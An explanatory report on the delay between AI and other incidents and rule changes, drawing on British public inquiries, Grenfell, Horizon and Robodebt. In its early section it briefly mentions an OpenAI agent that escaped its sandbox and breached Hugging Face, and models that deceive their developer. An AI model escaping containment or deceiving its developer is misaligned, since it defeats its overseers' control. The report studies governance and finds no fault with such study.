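# How Long AI Incident Investigations Take to Change the Rules, and How to Shorten the Delay

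## From an incident to a rule, and what "in time" means

When an automated system causes harm, a government inquiry, an accident board, a regulator, a court, or the company that built the system usually investigates. The investigators publish some or all of their findings, and a legislature or regulator sometimes changes the rules as a result. While this happens, the same system or others like it may keep running, and its makers may replace it with something the investigators never examined. Replacement is a bigger concern in artificial intelligence than in most industries because developers release new models every few months.

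The United Kingdom had a case of this kind in the winter of 2025–26, when people used Grok, the AI tool on the social network X, to make sexualised edits of images. Parliament had already made it a crime to create an intimate image of an adult without consent. The offence was in the Data (Use and Access) Act, which received royal assent on 19 June 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline, but it could not take effect until a minister signed regulations to start it. The Grok controversy prompted the government to act, according to the law firm Wiggin (2026). A minister at the Ministry of Justice (2026) signed the regulations on 15 January 2026, and the offence came into force on 6 February, 232 days after the Act became law. Levitt (2026), in *Intimate Image Abuse*, a written answer to Parliament, explained that such gaps give the criminal justice system time to prepare.

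That rule at least existed when the failure happened. More often nobody has written it yet, and it arrives months or years later.

### Incidents and near misses

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system causes harm or breaches a limit set to prevent harm. The part about harm follows the definition of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which covers injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025, *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*). The part about limits covers events such as the July 2026 breach of the AI company Hugging Face by an OpenAI agent that had escaped its sandbox, a closed test environment (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security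 concerns*).

A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not. For example, a hospital's software cancels an urgent operation, but a clerk restores it the same afternoon.

Definitions of "incident" differ on whether they include near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts near misses as one type of incident, while the OECD uses a separate term, "AI hazard", for events that could plausibly lead to harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the laws and finds that the EU AI Act's definition of "serious incident" requires harm that has already happened, whereas California's SB 53 also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer, even if nobody has been harmed. Because a near miss doesn't trigger a report under the EU definition,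 authorities may not learn of a fault until it hurts someone. Mature high-risk industries look for near misses systematically, but the same paper found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

### Who investigates

Investigators differ in what they can compel, what they publish and what they can change.

A public inquiry is a temporary, independent investigation set up by a government to examine a matter of public concern. Australia's equivalent is the royal commission. The Institute for Government's *Public inquiries* explains that, among British inquiries, only those held under the Inquiries Act 2005 can compel witnesses and documents. The British government regards preventing recurrence as the main purpose of inquiries. But an inquiry cannot change a rule or find anyone guilty or liable, and its terms of reference may not ask for recommendations.

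A standing investigator is a permanent body that looks for the causes of accidents and recommends changes, but does not write rules or assign legal blame. The best-known example is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which can subpoena evidence and publishes its reports but relies on others to carry out its recommendations. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how governments might oversee AI systems in use, treats aviation's separation of airlines, regulators and investigators as essential because, without it, operators tend to suppress incident reports and regulators tend to politicise them. The United States has no such body for AI, though a bipartisan bill would create a cyber and AI review board (DiMolfetta, 2026).

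Regulators can often both compel evidence and change the rules. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that authorities under the EU AI Act have extensive investigative powers and may evaluate any system that presents a risk. Some regulators also have delegated power, meaning authority from a legislature to make or change rules without a new statute, so they can turn a finding into a rule without waiting for anyone else. But people tell less to a body that can fine them. Wei and Heim studied nine safety-critical industries in the United States and concluded that, for roughly this reason, reporting systems rarely serve learning and accountability at once. A regulator's advisers may lack its powers. The AI Act's scientific panel of independent experts can raise concerns, but *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that the panel cannot itself compel access or require action.

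Courts tend to take over where no specific rule exists. A court can force the parties to produce evidence, and its judgment is normally public, but its order binds only those parties. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, gives the example of Robert Tappan Morris. In 1988 Morris, a graduate student, released a program that spread to between 5% and 10% of all machines on the internet within a day. A court convicted him under a 1986 computer fraud statute, but the weaknesses that his program had exploited remained.

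The company itself usually knows first and can change its product the same day. It also holds most of the evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists what an investigator of an AI agent (a system that takes actions itself to carry out tasks) is likely to need: activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. The EU AI Act requires providers to investigate their own incidents, but *Regulating AI Agents* finds no specific requirement that they report the result. A company could therefore understand a failure within a week while its competitors remain exposed to it.

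### The four intervals

The delay between an incident and a working rule divides into four intervals. An invented case helps to keep them apart.

Suppose a hospital group uses an AI tool to book follow-up appointments. On 1 March 2023 an update makes the tool skip every patient whose record holds two surnames. A ward manager spots the pattern on 30 April. The health regulator investigates and publishes its findings on 24 February 2024. The health ministry adopts a rule on 1 October 2024 and gives hospitals until 1 April 2025 to comply, which they do.

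| Interval | Runs from | Runs to | Days in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection time | Start of the incident | Discovery by someone able to act on it | 60 |
| Investigation time | Discovery | Published findings | 300 |
| Decision time | Published findings | Adopted rule | 220 |
| Start-up time | Adoption of the rule | The day it applies and works in practice | 182 |
| Total | | | 762 |

The investigation is the longest of the four, but halving it would save only 150 of the 762 days. The ministry and the hospitals together account for more of the delay than the investigators do.

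Detection requires "someone able to act", so if a receptionist hears complaints in March and has nobody to tell, the incident still counts as undetected. Automated monitoring shortens this interval less than one might expect. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of failures in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitoring software, reported 38.3% of the incidents. The definitions include "works in practice" because a rule can be in force on paper before anyone can comply with it or enforce it.

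The intervals do not always come in this order. Parliament adopted the British image offence before the Grok controversy, so no decision time followed the incident and the whole delay was start-up time. An authority may also issue an interim measure, which is a temporary order or rule made before the investigation ends. If the regulator had told the hospital group to switch the tool off on 5 May 2023, patients there would have been safe within five days of discovery, but every other hospital would still have had to wait for the rule.

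This report also distinguishes four kinds of progress. A change is *recommended* when an investigator proposes it, *accepted* when the government agrees to it, *implemented* when somebody has carried it out, and *legislated* when a legislature has put it into a statute. A government can accept a recommendation and then do nothing. The hospital group could implement a fix without any law, and the British offence was legislated 232 days before it took effect. Even a long-established investigator has to lobby for legislation. *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation* (Shepardson, 2026) reported that in July 2026 the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, was urging Congress to end a standoff of several months over competing aviation safety measures.

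A stated intention to regulate is weaker than any of these. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in December 2026 US House Democrats signalled that they would investigate AI firms and push for new rules, while Republicans complained that the government was not enforcing existing laws.

### Two tests of "in time"

A rule comes in time, roughly speaking, if it applies before a similar failure recurs and before the technology has changed so much that the finding no longer fits. A count of days does not show whether the rule met either condition.

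Suppose that on 10 November 2024 a second hospital group's booking tool starts skipping patients with two surnames. The ministry adopted its rule 40 days earlier, but hospitals do not yet have to follow it, so the rule fails the recurrence test. The result depends heavily on which failures count as "similar". Almost every rule is late if any software error in any hospital counts, but almost none is if the same bug has to occur in the same product. A workable definition is that a second failure is similar if the rule would have prevented it, had the rule applied by then. Passing the test does not show that a rule worked, since a failure may not recur for reasons unrelated to the rule.

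Suppose that in January 2025 the first group replaces its tool with an AI agent that reads each patient's whole record and does not use a surname field. A ministry rule that requires hospitals to test how their software handles surnames would no longer be relevant to that tool, but one that requires them to check every week that each discharged patient has an appointment would work as well as before. So passing the second test depends on how a rule is drafted as well as on speed, and a rule about outcomes will generally stay useful longer than one about a mechanism. Sidhu and colleagues similarly point out that a scheme for classifying incidents by technical method, if drawn up before the transformer (the design behind today's language models), would now put most incidents under "other".

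### The evidence dilemma

Regulating early is also risky, because measures that a government adopts on limited evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary. But if it waits for stronger evidence, society may be unprepared when the harm comes, or mitigation may no longer be possible. Bommasani and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma", a term they take from an international expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

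Later work has kept this idea and added to it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, which is worse than wasting effort on them. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence public commenters submitted to US federal agencies, notes that no single body is in a position to form an expert consensus on AI. Evidence can therefore exist for some time before regulators agree on what it means.

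The California answer is to begin with rules that produce evidence, such as public disclosure by developers, access for outside researchers, and a system for reporting harms after release. This seems sensible, since an unnecessary reporting duty probably does less harm than an unnecessary ban. But the dilemma remains, because someone still has to decide when the evidence is good enough for a stricter rule.

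The history that Bommasani and colleagues gather is mainly about the harm caused by waiting. In their three long case studies, on internet security, tobacco and the energy industry's knowledge of climate change, action came too late or was too weak. The tobacco case suggests that acting quickly is not enough. The US Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964, and the first federal regulation followed in 1966, which is quick for a national rule. But that rule required only a one-line warning that smoking "may be hazardous", after companies had lobbied against anything stronger. The large legal settlement with the states came in 1998.

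The evidence dilemma resembles the "dilemma of control" that the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. Early in a technology's life, people can still control it but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. But *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes his observation that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". This happens because firms, workers and customers come to depend on the technology and resist changes to it. Genus and Stirling add that scholars cite the dilemma far more than they engage with the rest of Collingridge's work, which was largely about remedies: keeping several technical options open, favouring decisions that are easy to correct, and managing entrenchment before it sets in.

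Experience shows that timely control is possible, although the dilemma, taken literally, would rule it out. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on four decades of environmental and safety regulation, argues that the dilemma makes control harder but not impossible. Manufacturers put millions of dirty cars on the road before anyone started to clean them up, but regulators still caught up because the chemistry of exhaust gases stayed the same from one model to the next. Civil aviation and nuclear power did well because a fairly small number of competent organisations built precaution into their equipment and routines. According to the article, control is harder when a technology causes harm in a new way, when the risk depends on how people respond to it, and when the capabilities are diffuse and poorly defined. General-purpose AI arguably fits all three descriptions.

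Fast turnover of models makes matters worse, because it undermines the assumption that knowledge builds up while the technology spreads. Bommasani and colleagues released a draft on 18 March 2025. In the final version, released 91 days later on 17 June, they reported that evidence of some serious risks had grown since the draft. In February the AI company Anthropic had warned that its next model might well need stricter safeguards. By May it had released Claude Opus 4 with added safeguards, because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Bommasani and colleagues listed Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.0 and OpenAI's o3 among the most capable models of March 2025, and newer models have since replaced all three. An inquiry that opened in March 2025 and took the British average of just over three years would report in the spring of 2028.

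By then its findings about those models might be mostly of historical interest, while more businesses would depend on AI products and would be harder to change. In Collingridge's account, ignorance eventually ends, but these models change so quickly that some of it returns with every release, while the entrenchment remains.

How widely and how long a finding applies depends on what it is about. Bommasani and colleagues note that different developers' models often share weaknesses, and that techniques for getting round one language model's safeguards have worked on many others. Findings about organisations, such as who kept the logs or who had the authority to shut a system down, probably apply for even longer.

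## Britain's public inquiries since 1990

Few of Britain's public inquiries have dealt with software, but together they are a long record of what happens between a failure and a change in the rules. Ministers across the United Kingdom launched 63 inquiries in the 20 years from 2005, compared with 41 in the previous 20 years, according to the Institute for Government. In January 2026, 27 were under way or announced, the most ever at one time.

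### How long they take

The completed inquiries launched since 1990 took an average of just over three years to report. The shortest, on ministers' conduct in the Hinduja affair, took 45 days. The longest, into deaths in Northern Ireland linked to hyponatraemia (low blood sodium), took 13 years and three months.

In its December 2025 report on inquiries, the Institute for Government measures each inquiry from the minister's announcement to the final report. It leaves out inquiries that are still running, which probably makes the average too low. For example, it excludes the undercover policing inquiry, which dates from 2015 and is unfinished after eleven years.

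The National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, measured the same interval for a smaller group of 26 inquiries that had started and finished since 2005. Its *Investigation into government-funded inquiries* (2018) found a similar average of 40 months. *Public inquiries: are they fit for purpose?* (Williams, 2026), a paper for the Nuffield Foundation, repeats a lower figure of about two and a half years, but that figure comes from 2017 work by the Institute for Government, and inquiries have been getting longer.

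Statutory inquiries, which can compel evidence, have taken about twice as long on average as non-statutory ones, but the audit office's figures give some reason to doubt that the legal powers cause the delay. Among the ten inquiries it examined closely, the six statutory ones averaged about 33 months and the four non-statutory ones about 40. The Iraq Inquiry, which had no statutory powers and took seven years, accounts for the higher non-statutory average. Scope probably affects an inquiry's length at least as much as legal form does.

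Starting an inquiry without statutory powers to save time can also slow it down. The inquiries into the Post Office, child sexual abuse and Edinburgh's trams all began this way and had to become statutory later, which the Institute for Government says delayed them.

All these averages are measured from the day a minister announces an inquiry, and most of the delay may already have happened by then. The table shows the audit office's ten cases.

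| Inquiry | Subject | Years from first incident to announcement | Months from announcement to final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leveson | Conduct of the press | 9 | 16 |
| Morecambe Bay | Hospital care | 9 | 17 |
| Detainee | Alleged British role in mistreating detainees overseas | 8 | 41 |
| Litvinenko | Death of Alexander Litvinenko | 7 | 17 |
| Iraq | Britain's part in the Iraq war | 6 | 84 |
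| Harris | Deaths in custody | 6 | 16 |
| Mid Staffordshire | Oversight of a failing hospital trust | 5 | 31 |
| Al-Sweady | Alleged killings by British soldiers in Iraq | 5 | 60 |
| Azelle Rodney | Death of Azelle Rodney | 5 | 36 |
| Baha Mousa | Death of an Iraqi in British military custody | 4 | 39 |

In these ten cases, an average of 6.4 years passed between the first incident and the creation of the inquiry, even though the National Audit Office rounded the years down. The inquiries themselves took almost exactly three years on average. The whole process, from first incident to final report, therefore averaged more than nine years, about two-thirds of which passed before the inquiry was set up. The ten cases are not a random sample, because the auditors took two from each of the five departments that had sponsored the most inquiries. For scandals that unfolded slowly, the count begins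 with the first event.

Slow detection explains only part of this. The auditors examined five of the ten in more detail, and each had already been through another process, such as an inquest, a police investigation or a court martial. The army knew at once that Baha Mousa had died in its custody, and most of the wait was taken up by investigations that did not settle the matter. The government announced an inquiry because the court martial had not established the full facts or identified wider failings, and because a court might otherwise have ordered one.

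### Where the time goes

Once a minister has announced an inquiry, the early stages are short on average. The National Audit Office found that agreeing the terms of reference and appointing the chair and team took 5% of the time, preparing for hearings 10%, the hearings themselves 40%, and producing the report 45%. In a 40-month inquiry, the report would take 18 months.

Some inquiries have started much more slowly than average. The undercover policing inquiry took five years to reach its opening session, largely because it and the Metropolitan Police disagreed about what information to disclose and how witnesses should give evidence. The inquiry into the death of Jermaine Baker spent longer getting organised than sitting. Finding a chair can also delay the start, particularly when victims distrust the professions that chairs usually come from. The child sexual abuse inquiry was on its fourth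 chair by the end of 2017. Ministers announced an inquiry into the Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys health trust in December 2025, but it still had no chair in September 2026, according to the Institute for Government.

Hearings are long because inquiries collect evidence on a large scale. On average, those in the audit office's sample for which it had data heard about 200 witnesses over 102 days and considered more than 52,000 documents. Parliamentary select committees looking into comparable subjects heard at most 31 witnesses over six days. Inquiries under the 2005 Act must operate in public, but they don't have to hear so much of their evidence orally. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry held almost 400 days of public evidence sessions, whereas New Zealand's royal commission on Covid-19 held five and the Dutch and Swedish inquiries held none. The Institute for Government blames precedent for the long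 hearings, saying that each new team starts more or less from scratch and copies the courtroom format it knows.

Before publishing a report, the chair must write to anyone it will criticise significantly and give them a reasonable chance to respond, a process lawyers call "Maxwellisation". Recipients consult their own lawyers, ask for extensions and send detailed replies that the inquiry must consider. The chair of the Mid Staffordshire inquiry estimated that this added six months. A 2016 review for the Treasury Select Committee concluded that common law does not require the process if people have already had ample opportunity to answer the criticism, but that the Inquiry Rules of 2006 had in effect made it a duty. The government agreed to reconsider the rules but had not reached a decision when the auditors reported in 2018.

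Report-writing times in the sample ran from 22 days, for Morecambe Bay, to more than five years, for Iraq.

Criminal investigations can end an inquiry, because witnesses may refuse to give evidence that could incriminate them. The Detainee Inquiry waited for two police investigations to finish, and the government closed it when the police announced a third. But an inquiry can sometimes run alongside prosecutions, as the one into abuse at Muckamore Abbey Hospital in Northern Ireland did. When a defendant tried to have it suspended, the minister refused, and the Supreme Court upheld the refusal.

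Long inquiries also continue after the people who ordered them have left office. Britain had five prime ministers during the seven-year Grenfell inquiry, and the department responsible had seven secretaries of state.

### What became of the recommendations

Between 1990 and 2024, 54 inquiries made 3,175 recommendations, or about 59 each. Nobody knows how many were carried out. The National Audit Office found in 2018 that no organisation in government or Parliament was responsible for checking. Select committees could do it, but the Institute for Government found in 2017 that they had fully followed up only six of 68 inquiries.

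The auditors could trace the government's responses to 620 recommendations from eight inquiries. The government accepted 45%, gave a qualified answer such as "accepted in principle" to 33%, rejected 7%, and gave no clear response to 15%. Nearly half of the 620 came from the Mid Staffordshire inquiry, so that inquiry heavily influences the percentages. They also measure only acceptance, not whether the government carried out the recommendations. The chair of the inquiry into Brook House, an immigration detention centre at Gatwick, said a year after reporting that the government had implemented one of her 33 recommendations.

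The best-known count of adopted inquiry recommendations comes from the Thirlwall Inquiry, which is examining events at the Countess of Chester Hospital after a court convicted a nurse, Lucy Letby, of murdering babies there. According to the Institute for Government, the inquiry's lawyers reviewed earlier inquiries and found that 302 of more than 1,400 recommendations, roughly one in five, had been adopted.

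The table behind this figure covers only inquiries in England and Wales into healthcare or the safeguarding of vulnerable people, according to the Thirlwall Inquiry's *30 Inquiries in 30 years examined*. It excludes inquiries into fires, policing or computer systems. The table also relied on publicly available information. For example, the inquiry into children's heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary made recommendations about hospital managers in July 2001. For some of these, the table's source is the health department's response of January 2002. That response shows what the government intended after six months, so the table could easily miss changes that hospitals made later.

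Officials at the Department of Health and Social Care and NHS England have since added their own account, reviewing the recommendations one by one in September 2024. The Thirlwall Inquiry (2026) published the expanded table on 27 February 2026. This makes up for some of the missing evidence, but the responsible bodies are assessing their own work. The part of the table that deals with Bristol, the Thirlwall Inquiry's *Bristol Royal Infirmary Inquiry* (2024), includes the officials' warning that "implemented" does not mean a measure is consistently effective.

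The officials' categories also need careful reading. The Bristol inquiry recommended that a regulatory body oversee health service managers, as one does for doctors, and the government agreed only in part. The officials marked this recommendation "superseded", yet they noted beside it that a new government had promised to regulate managers and that the department was exploring how, so it was still under consideration 23 years after the inquiry made it. They marked a second Bristol recommendation, that clinicians should prove their competence before becoming managers, as implemented and ongoing. In support, they cited a regulation on the fitness of directors that has applied to health trusts since November 2014, more than 13 years after Bristol reported.

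The one-in-five figure fairly reflects the public evidence on health inquiries as of 2024, but applying it to inquiries in general would be a mistake.

None of these counts separates the recommendations that needed legislation from those that needed only new guidance or training, so we cannot calculate how often an inquiry's findings become law. Williams gives examples, including handgun controls after the Dunblane school shooting, offshore safety rules after the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster, and a vetting scheme for people who work with children after the Soham murders, but adds that some of these laws might have been passed without any inquiry. The time between a disaster and a new law varies widely. Parliament passed the first Dunblane legislation in February 1997, less than a year after the shooting. The law on protecting public venues that followed the Manchester Arena bombing of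 May 2017 received royal assent in April 2025, and the government allowed at least another two years before it would apply.

There is also some evidence that problems recurred after they had been identified. A House of Lords committee concluded that acting on the Bristol recommendations of 2001 might have avoided deaths at Mid Staffordshire. Sir John Saunders, who chaired the Manchester Arena inquiry, wrote that failings identified after the London bombings of 7 July 2005 had not been adequately dealt with and happened again in Manchester. Such judgments can't be much more certain than "might have", but in both cases someone had described the problem in writing years before it recurred.

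### Post Office Horizon

The case closest to an AI incident is the Post Office's Horizon system, accounting software from Fujitsu that was installed in branches from 1999. Faults in the software could make it show shortfalls that did not exist. The Post Office held the sub-postmasters who ran its branches liable for the shortfalls, and courts convicted more than 900 people between 1999 and 2015 in cases that involved Horizon evidence. Horizon resembles Australia's Robodebt scheme, in which an automated calculation also produced debts that people did not owe.

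Sub-postmasters had complained about Horizon from its early years, but the Post Office, which was able to act, defended it. The High Court made the decisive finding on 16 December 2019, about twenty years after the software was introduced. In a group action led by the former sub-postmaster Alan Bates, it ruled that bugs, errors and defects in Horizon had caused discrepancies in branch accounts.

The judgment pushed the government into holding an inquiry. Paul Scully, the minister responsible, wanted it to be non-statutory "purely and simply for speed", and it began that way in September 2020. The government gave it statutory powers in June 2021. The first volume of its report, on the human cost and compensation, came out in July 2025.

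Parliament had already acted by then. In the first week of January 2024 the television drama *Mr Bates vs The Post Office* brought the scandal to millions of viewers, and on 10 January the prime minister promised legislation. The Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act, which quashed convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland as a group, received royal assent on 24 May, 135 days later. The court's finding about the software had been available for more than four years, but Parliament acted only once public attention had changed. Williams suggests that such dramas may have influenced public thinking more than the inquiries they draw on, although the inquiry's hearings had been supplying evidence since 2022.

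The Act dealt with the consequences for those already convicted but did not change a rule of evidence that had made the convictions easier to obtain. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999, and courts have since presumed that a computer was working unless there is evidence that it was not. Such evidence was hard for sub-postmasters to produce because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the technical records.

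The Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on changing the presumption in January 2025, five years after the judgment, and closed it that April with the presumption still in place. A call for evidence gathers opinions before a government proposes anything. Parliament had taken less than five months to undo past harm once it decided to, but the government had not yet proposed a rule to protect future defendants accused on evidence from a faulty program.

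The criminal investigation is slower still. In May 2026 the police commander in charge said it might take five years to complete. It covers 53 people.

### Grenfell Tower and the Hackitt review

After the Grenfell Tower fire, the government had building regulations and fire safety reviewed without waiting for the public inquiry to finish. The fire, on 14 June 2017 in a block of flats in west London, killed 72 people. The prime minister announced the inquiry the next day. On 28 July, ministers asked Dame Judith Hackitt, an engineer and former chair of the Health and Safety Executive, to lead the review.

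Hackitt's task was narrower than the inquiry's, because she had to identify what was wrong with the system of regulation but not how the fire had spread or who was to blame. She published interim findings in December 2017 and a final report on 17 May 2018, 293 days after her appointment. The inquiry published its first report, which covered the night of the fire, in October 2019 and its final report on 4 September 2024.

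The Building Safety Act 2022, which drew on Hackitt's review, received royal assent on 28 April 2022, more than two years before the inquiry's final report. Decision time, from Hackitt's final report to the Act, was 1,442 days, almost five times as long as her investigation. New controls on building work in tall residential blocks took effect after another 17 months, in October 2023. If Hackitt had finished in half the time, residents' wait of more than six years for these controls would have been about five months shorter.

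Ministers made the fastest substantive change by using delegated powers to amend the building regulations. The amendment, which Hackitt's report had not recommended, banned combustible materials in the outer walls of new tall residential buildings. It took effect in December 2018, eighteen months after the Grenfell Tower fire.

Legislating before the inquiry had finished meant revisiting some decisions. The final report recommended a single regulator for the construction industry, which went beyond the arrangements in the 2022 Act. That was a drawback, but probably a smaller one than leaving the old regime in place until 2024.

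An inquest in 2013 had already examined a fatal fire at Lakanal House, another London tower block. The Institute for Government cites a Lords report which found that Grenfell might have been prevented if the government had addressed the inquest's findings. Every rule that followed Grenfell was therefore late by the recurrence test.

### The case for taking time

People who defend long inquiries usually argue first that they help find the truth. Williams argues that this is an inquiry's primary purpose and that its other purposes depend on it, since nobody can learn from an event or hold anyone accountable for it from a false account. Inquiries often follow quicker investigations that failed, such as the Baha Mousa court martial. They also examine institutions that may have reasons to hide what happened. A fast inquiry that relied on the Post Office's description of Horizon would have reached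 the wrong conclusion.

Inquiries also take time to treat people fairly. A report can end a career, so people who may be criticised receive warning letters that give them a chance to correct mistakes before publication. Victims may want a formal inquiry too. Campaigners have generally pressed for statutory inquiries, even though they know these tend to be slower, because they do not trust officials to hand over documents voluntarily.

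The third argument is about trust in the state. Sir Brian Langstaff, who chaired the inquiry into the National Health Service's use of infected blood, wrote to the government in March 2026 that inquiries provide a form of justice "where other means cannot". He thought their value to the people harmed and to public understanding should count alongside their cost.

These arguments are plausible, but there is little evidence for the last. Williams, who is sympathetic to inquiries, found no systematic evaluation of whether they restore public trust or give victims a sense of resolution. The Institute for Government thinks that long delays now damage trust. The argument from truth also applies to some of an inquiry's work more than the rest. Establishing who lied, and when, may take years, but finding a gap in a safety rule often takes much less time.

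Some inquiries separate establishing what happened from preventing a recurrence. Canada's inquiry into contaminated drinking water at Walkerton in 2000 had one part on what happened and who was responsible, and another on how to protect water supplies. The Dutch Safety Board, a permanent body, carries out short investigations whose legal purpose is to prevent recurrence. In Britain, the Bichard Inquiry into the Soham murders focused on a limited set of failures, held 16 days of public hearings and reported within eight months. The Institute for Government considers it one of Britain's most effective inquiries. But its subject was unusually narrow, and the same approach might have failed with Horizon, where the Post Office was still denying the problem.

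### Attempts at reform

Efforts to improve inquiries have been delayed, as the inquiries themselves have. A Lords committee reviewed the 2005 Act in 2014 and called for a central unit to retain expertise between inquiries. The government rejected the idea but promised other improvements, including updated guidance and a review of the rules on warning letters. Four years later, the National Audit Office found that the government had kept none of those promises. The Cabinet Office set up an inquiries unit in 2019. Under its guidance, every inquiry should write a paper on lessons for its successors, but of the 25 or more inquiries that have finished since the guidance appeared, very few have done so.

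A second Lords committee published *Public inquiries: Enhancing public trust* in September 2024. The committee wanted a joint committee of both Houses to monitor what governments do with inquiries' recommendations, and it encouraged ministers to consider expert panels where they would normally appoint a single judge. In its 2025 reply, the government praised inquiries as an independent and trusted way to investigate complex problems. Williams concludes that neither this report nor the other recent reviews led the government to coordinate a programme of reform, and calls that "a significant political failure".

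There has been more progress on tracking. The Grenfell inquiry recommended a public record of recommendations and of the government's progress on each. The government created a web page, but in December 2025 it had dashboards for only four inquiries and links to reports for others. A dashboard cannot make a minister act, and it shares a weakness with the updated Thirlwall table, because both rely on departments to describe their own progress. It would at least make it easier to measure decision time, which now takes a researcher months for each inquiry.

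Langstaff went further and kept the infected blood inquiry open after its final report to monitor the government's response. He could do this only because his terms of reference covered the adequacy and timeliness of that response. Ministers could write the same words into the terms of any future inquiry without new legislation.

Williams proposes a larger change. A permanent Council of Inquiries would advise Parliament, Parliament could order an inquiry when ministers had refused one, and the council would then check on implementation. At present, the decision to hold an inquiry often belongs to the minister whose own department is under suspicion. The proposal addresses the years before an inquiry is announced, which accounted for most of the time lost in the audit office's ten cases. It would do less to shorten the inquiry itself, because Williams puts truth ahead of speed, although he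 also wants to move away from the courtroom model.

The reform nearest to becoming law is the Public Office (Accountability) Bill, or Hillsborough Law, named after the crush at a Sheffield football stadium in April 1989 that killed 97 Liverpool supporters. An independent panel found in 2012 that the police had covered up their own mistakes. The bill would require public authorities and officials to be candid with inquiries and investigations, with criminal penalties for some failures. That could shorten disputes over disclosure like those that delayed the undercover policing inquiry. The duty would also apply to non-statutory inquiries set up by ministers, so ministers could choose this quicker form without relying entirely on officials' goodwill. The Institute for Government notes that this duty to assist does not cover individuals and organisations outside the public sector.

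The government also plans to apply the duty to investigations of police misconduct and serious healthcare incidents, and to some ombudsman investigations, according to *Public Office (Accountability) Bill (Remaining Stages)*, a summary by Vaz, a member of Parliament. If those first investigations worked better, fewer families would have to campaign for an inquiry afterwards. This may be the bill's most useful effect on speed, because it affects the years before an inquiry is announced.

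The Public Office (Accountability) Bill has itself made slow progress. Ministers introduced it on 16 September 2025, 13 years after the panel's findings, and it went through committee in the Commons that November and December, as Hansard's *Public Office Accountability Bill carry over* (2026) records. It then stalled over whether it should cover the intelligence services. The Commons passed it unanimously on 14 July 2026, with those services included under a special procedure for sensitive information. Lawless (2026), in *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies*, expected the House of Lords to approve it within weeks. The Lords held its second reading, the first full debate, on 1 September, but UK Parliament's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill* (2026) still listed it as before the Lords on 26 November.

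One remaining dispute is whether the bill should bind members of Parliament and peers. ExecProsec's *Include all lawmakers under the Hillsborough Law*, a campaign petition, gives 7 December 2026 as the date of a vote on their exemption. Even after royal assent, the law would take time to come into effect. Levitt (2025), answering for the government in *Public Office (Accountability) Bill*, said it would not delay but gave no dates when asked when each part would take effect.

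## Robodebt and Australia's Royal Commission

From 2015 until late 2019, the Australian government ran a scheme, popularly known as Robodebt, that demanded repayment of welfare debts many people did not owe. A royal commission investigated it in less than eleven months, less than a third of the average time for British public inquiries. But more than three years after the commission reported, Australia still has no general law on how its government may automate decisions.

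### How averaging created debts

Centrelink, which pays welfare benefits in Australia, calculates them by the fortnight, and people generally receive less in fortnights when they earn more. For the years that Robodebt examined, the tax office usually held only a yearly total from each employer. Centrelink had compared its records with the tax office's long before 2015, and a mismatch was a sensible reason to ask questions. Under Robodebt, a mismatch could be enough to create a debt, according to BTW Media's reconstruction of the scheme. If people did not supply evidence of what they had earned and when, the system could divide the yearly total evenly across the fortnights and use the result to calculate an overpayment.

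Suppose a benefit pays $600 a fortnight to someone with no earnings, and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150. (The real rules were more complicated.) Mia earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year, a total of $26,000. She then loses her job and claims the benefit for the other 13. Averaged over all 26 fortnights, her earnings are $1,000 a fortnight.

| | What happened | What averaging assumes |
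|---|---|---|
| Earnings in each fortnight on the benefit | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | $600 | $175 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | $7,800 | $2,275 |
| Benefit Mia received | $7,800 | $7,800 |
| Debt | $0 | $5,525 |

The yearly total and the division are correct. The mistake is assuming that Mia earned $1,000 in fortnights when she had no job. To clear herself, she would have to find old payslips or ask her former employer for records.

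The software matched data and did arithmetic, which people would not now call AI. The scheme's first phase in 2015 was largely manual. Moving it online in 2016 greatly increased the number of cases and left recipients to do most of the work of disproving a debt.

Robodebt asserted debts of A$1.7 billion against 453,000 people, or about $3,750 each, according to the Australian Greens' *Robodebt*, a political party's policy paper. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a press statement, puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. The government that introduced the scheme had said it would save $4.7 billion, but the Royal Commission concluded that it had cost a net $565 million after refunds and other expenses. In June 2026, after the Commission's finding, the Federal Court approved the larger of two class-action settlements,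 which provides another $475 million in compensation.

### Why the early warnings did not stop it

While designing the scheme, officials received advice that using averages in this way would require a change in the law, but the government went ahead without one. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a former general manager at the Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, had intentionally misled officers of another department during work on the 2015 cabinet submission, according to Kate Chaney MP's *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026).

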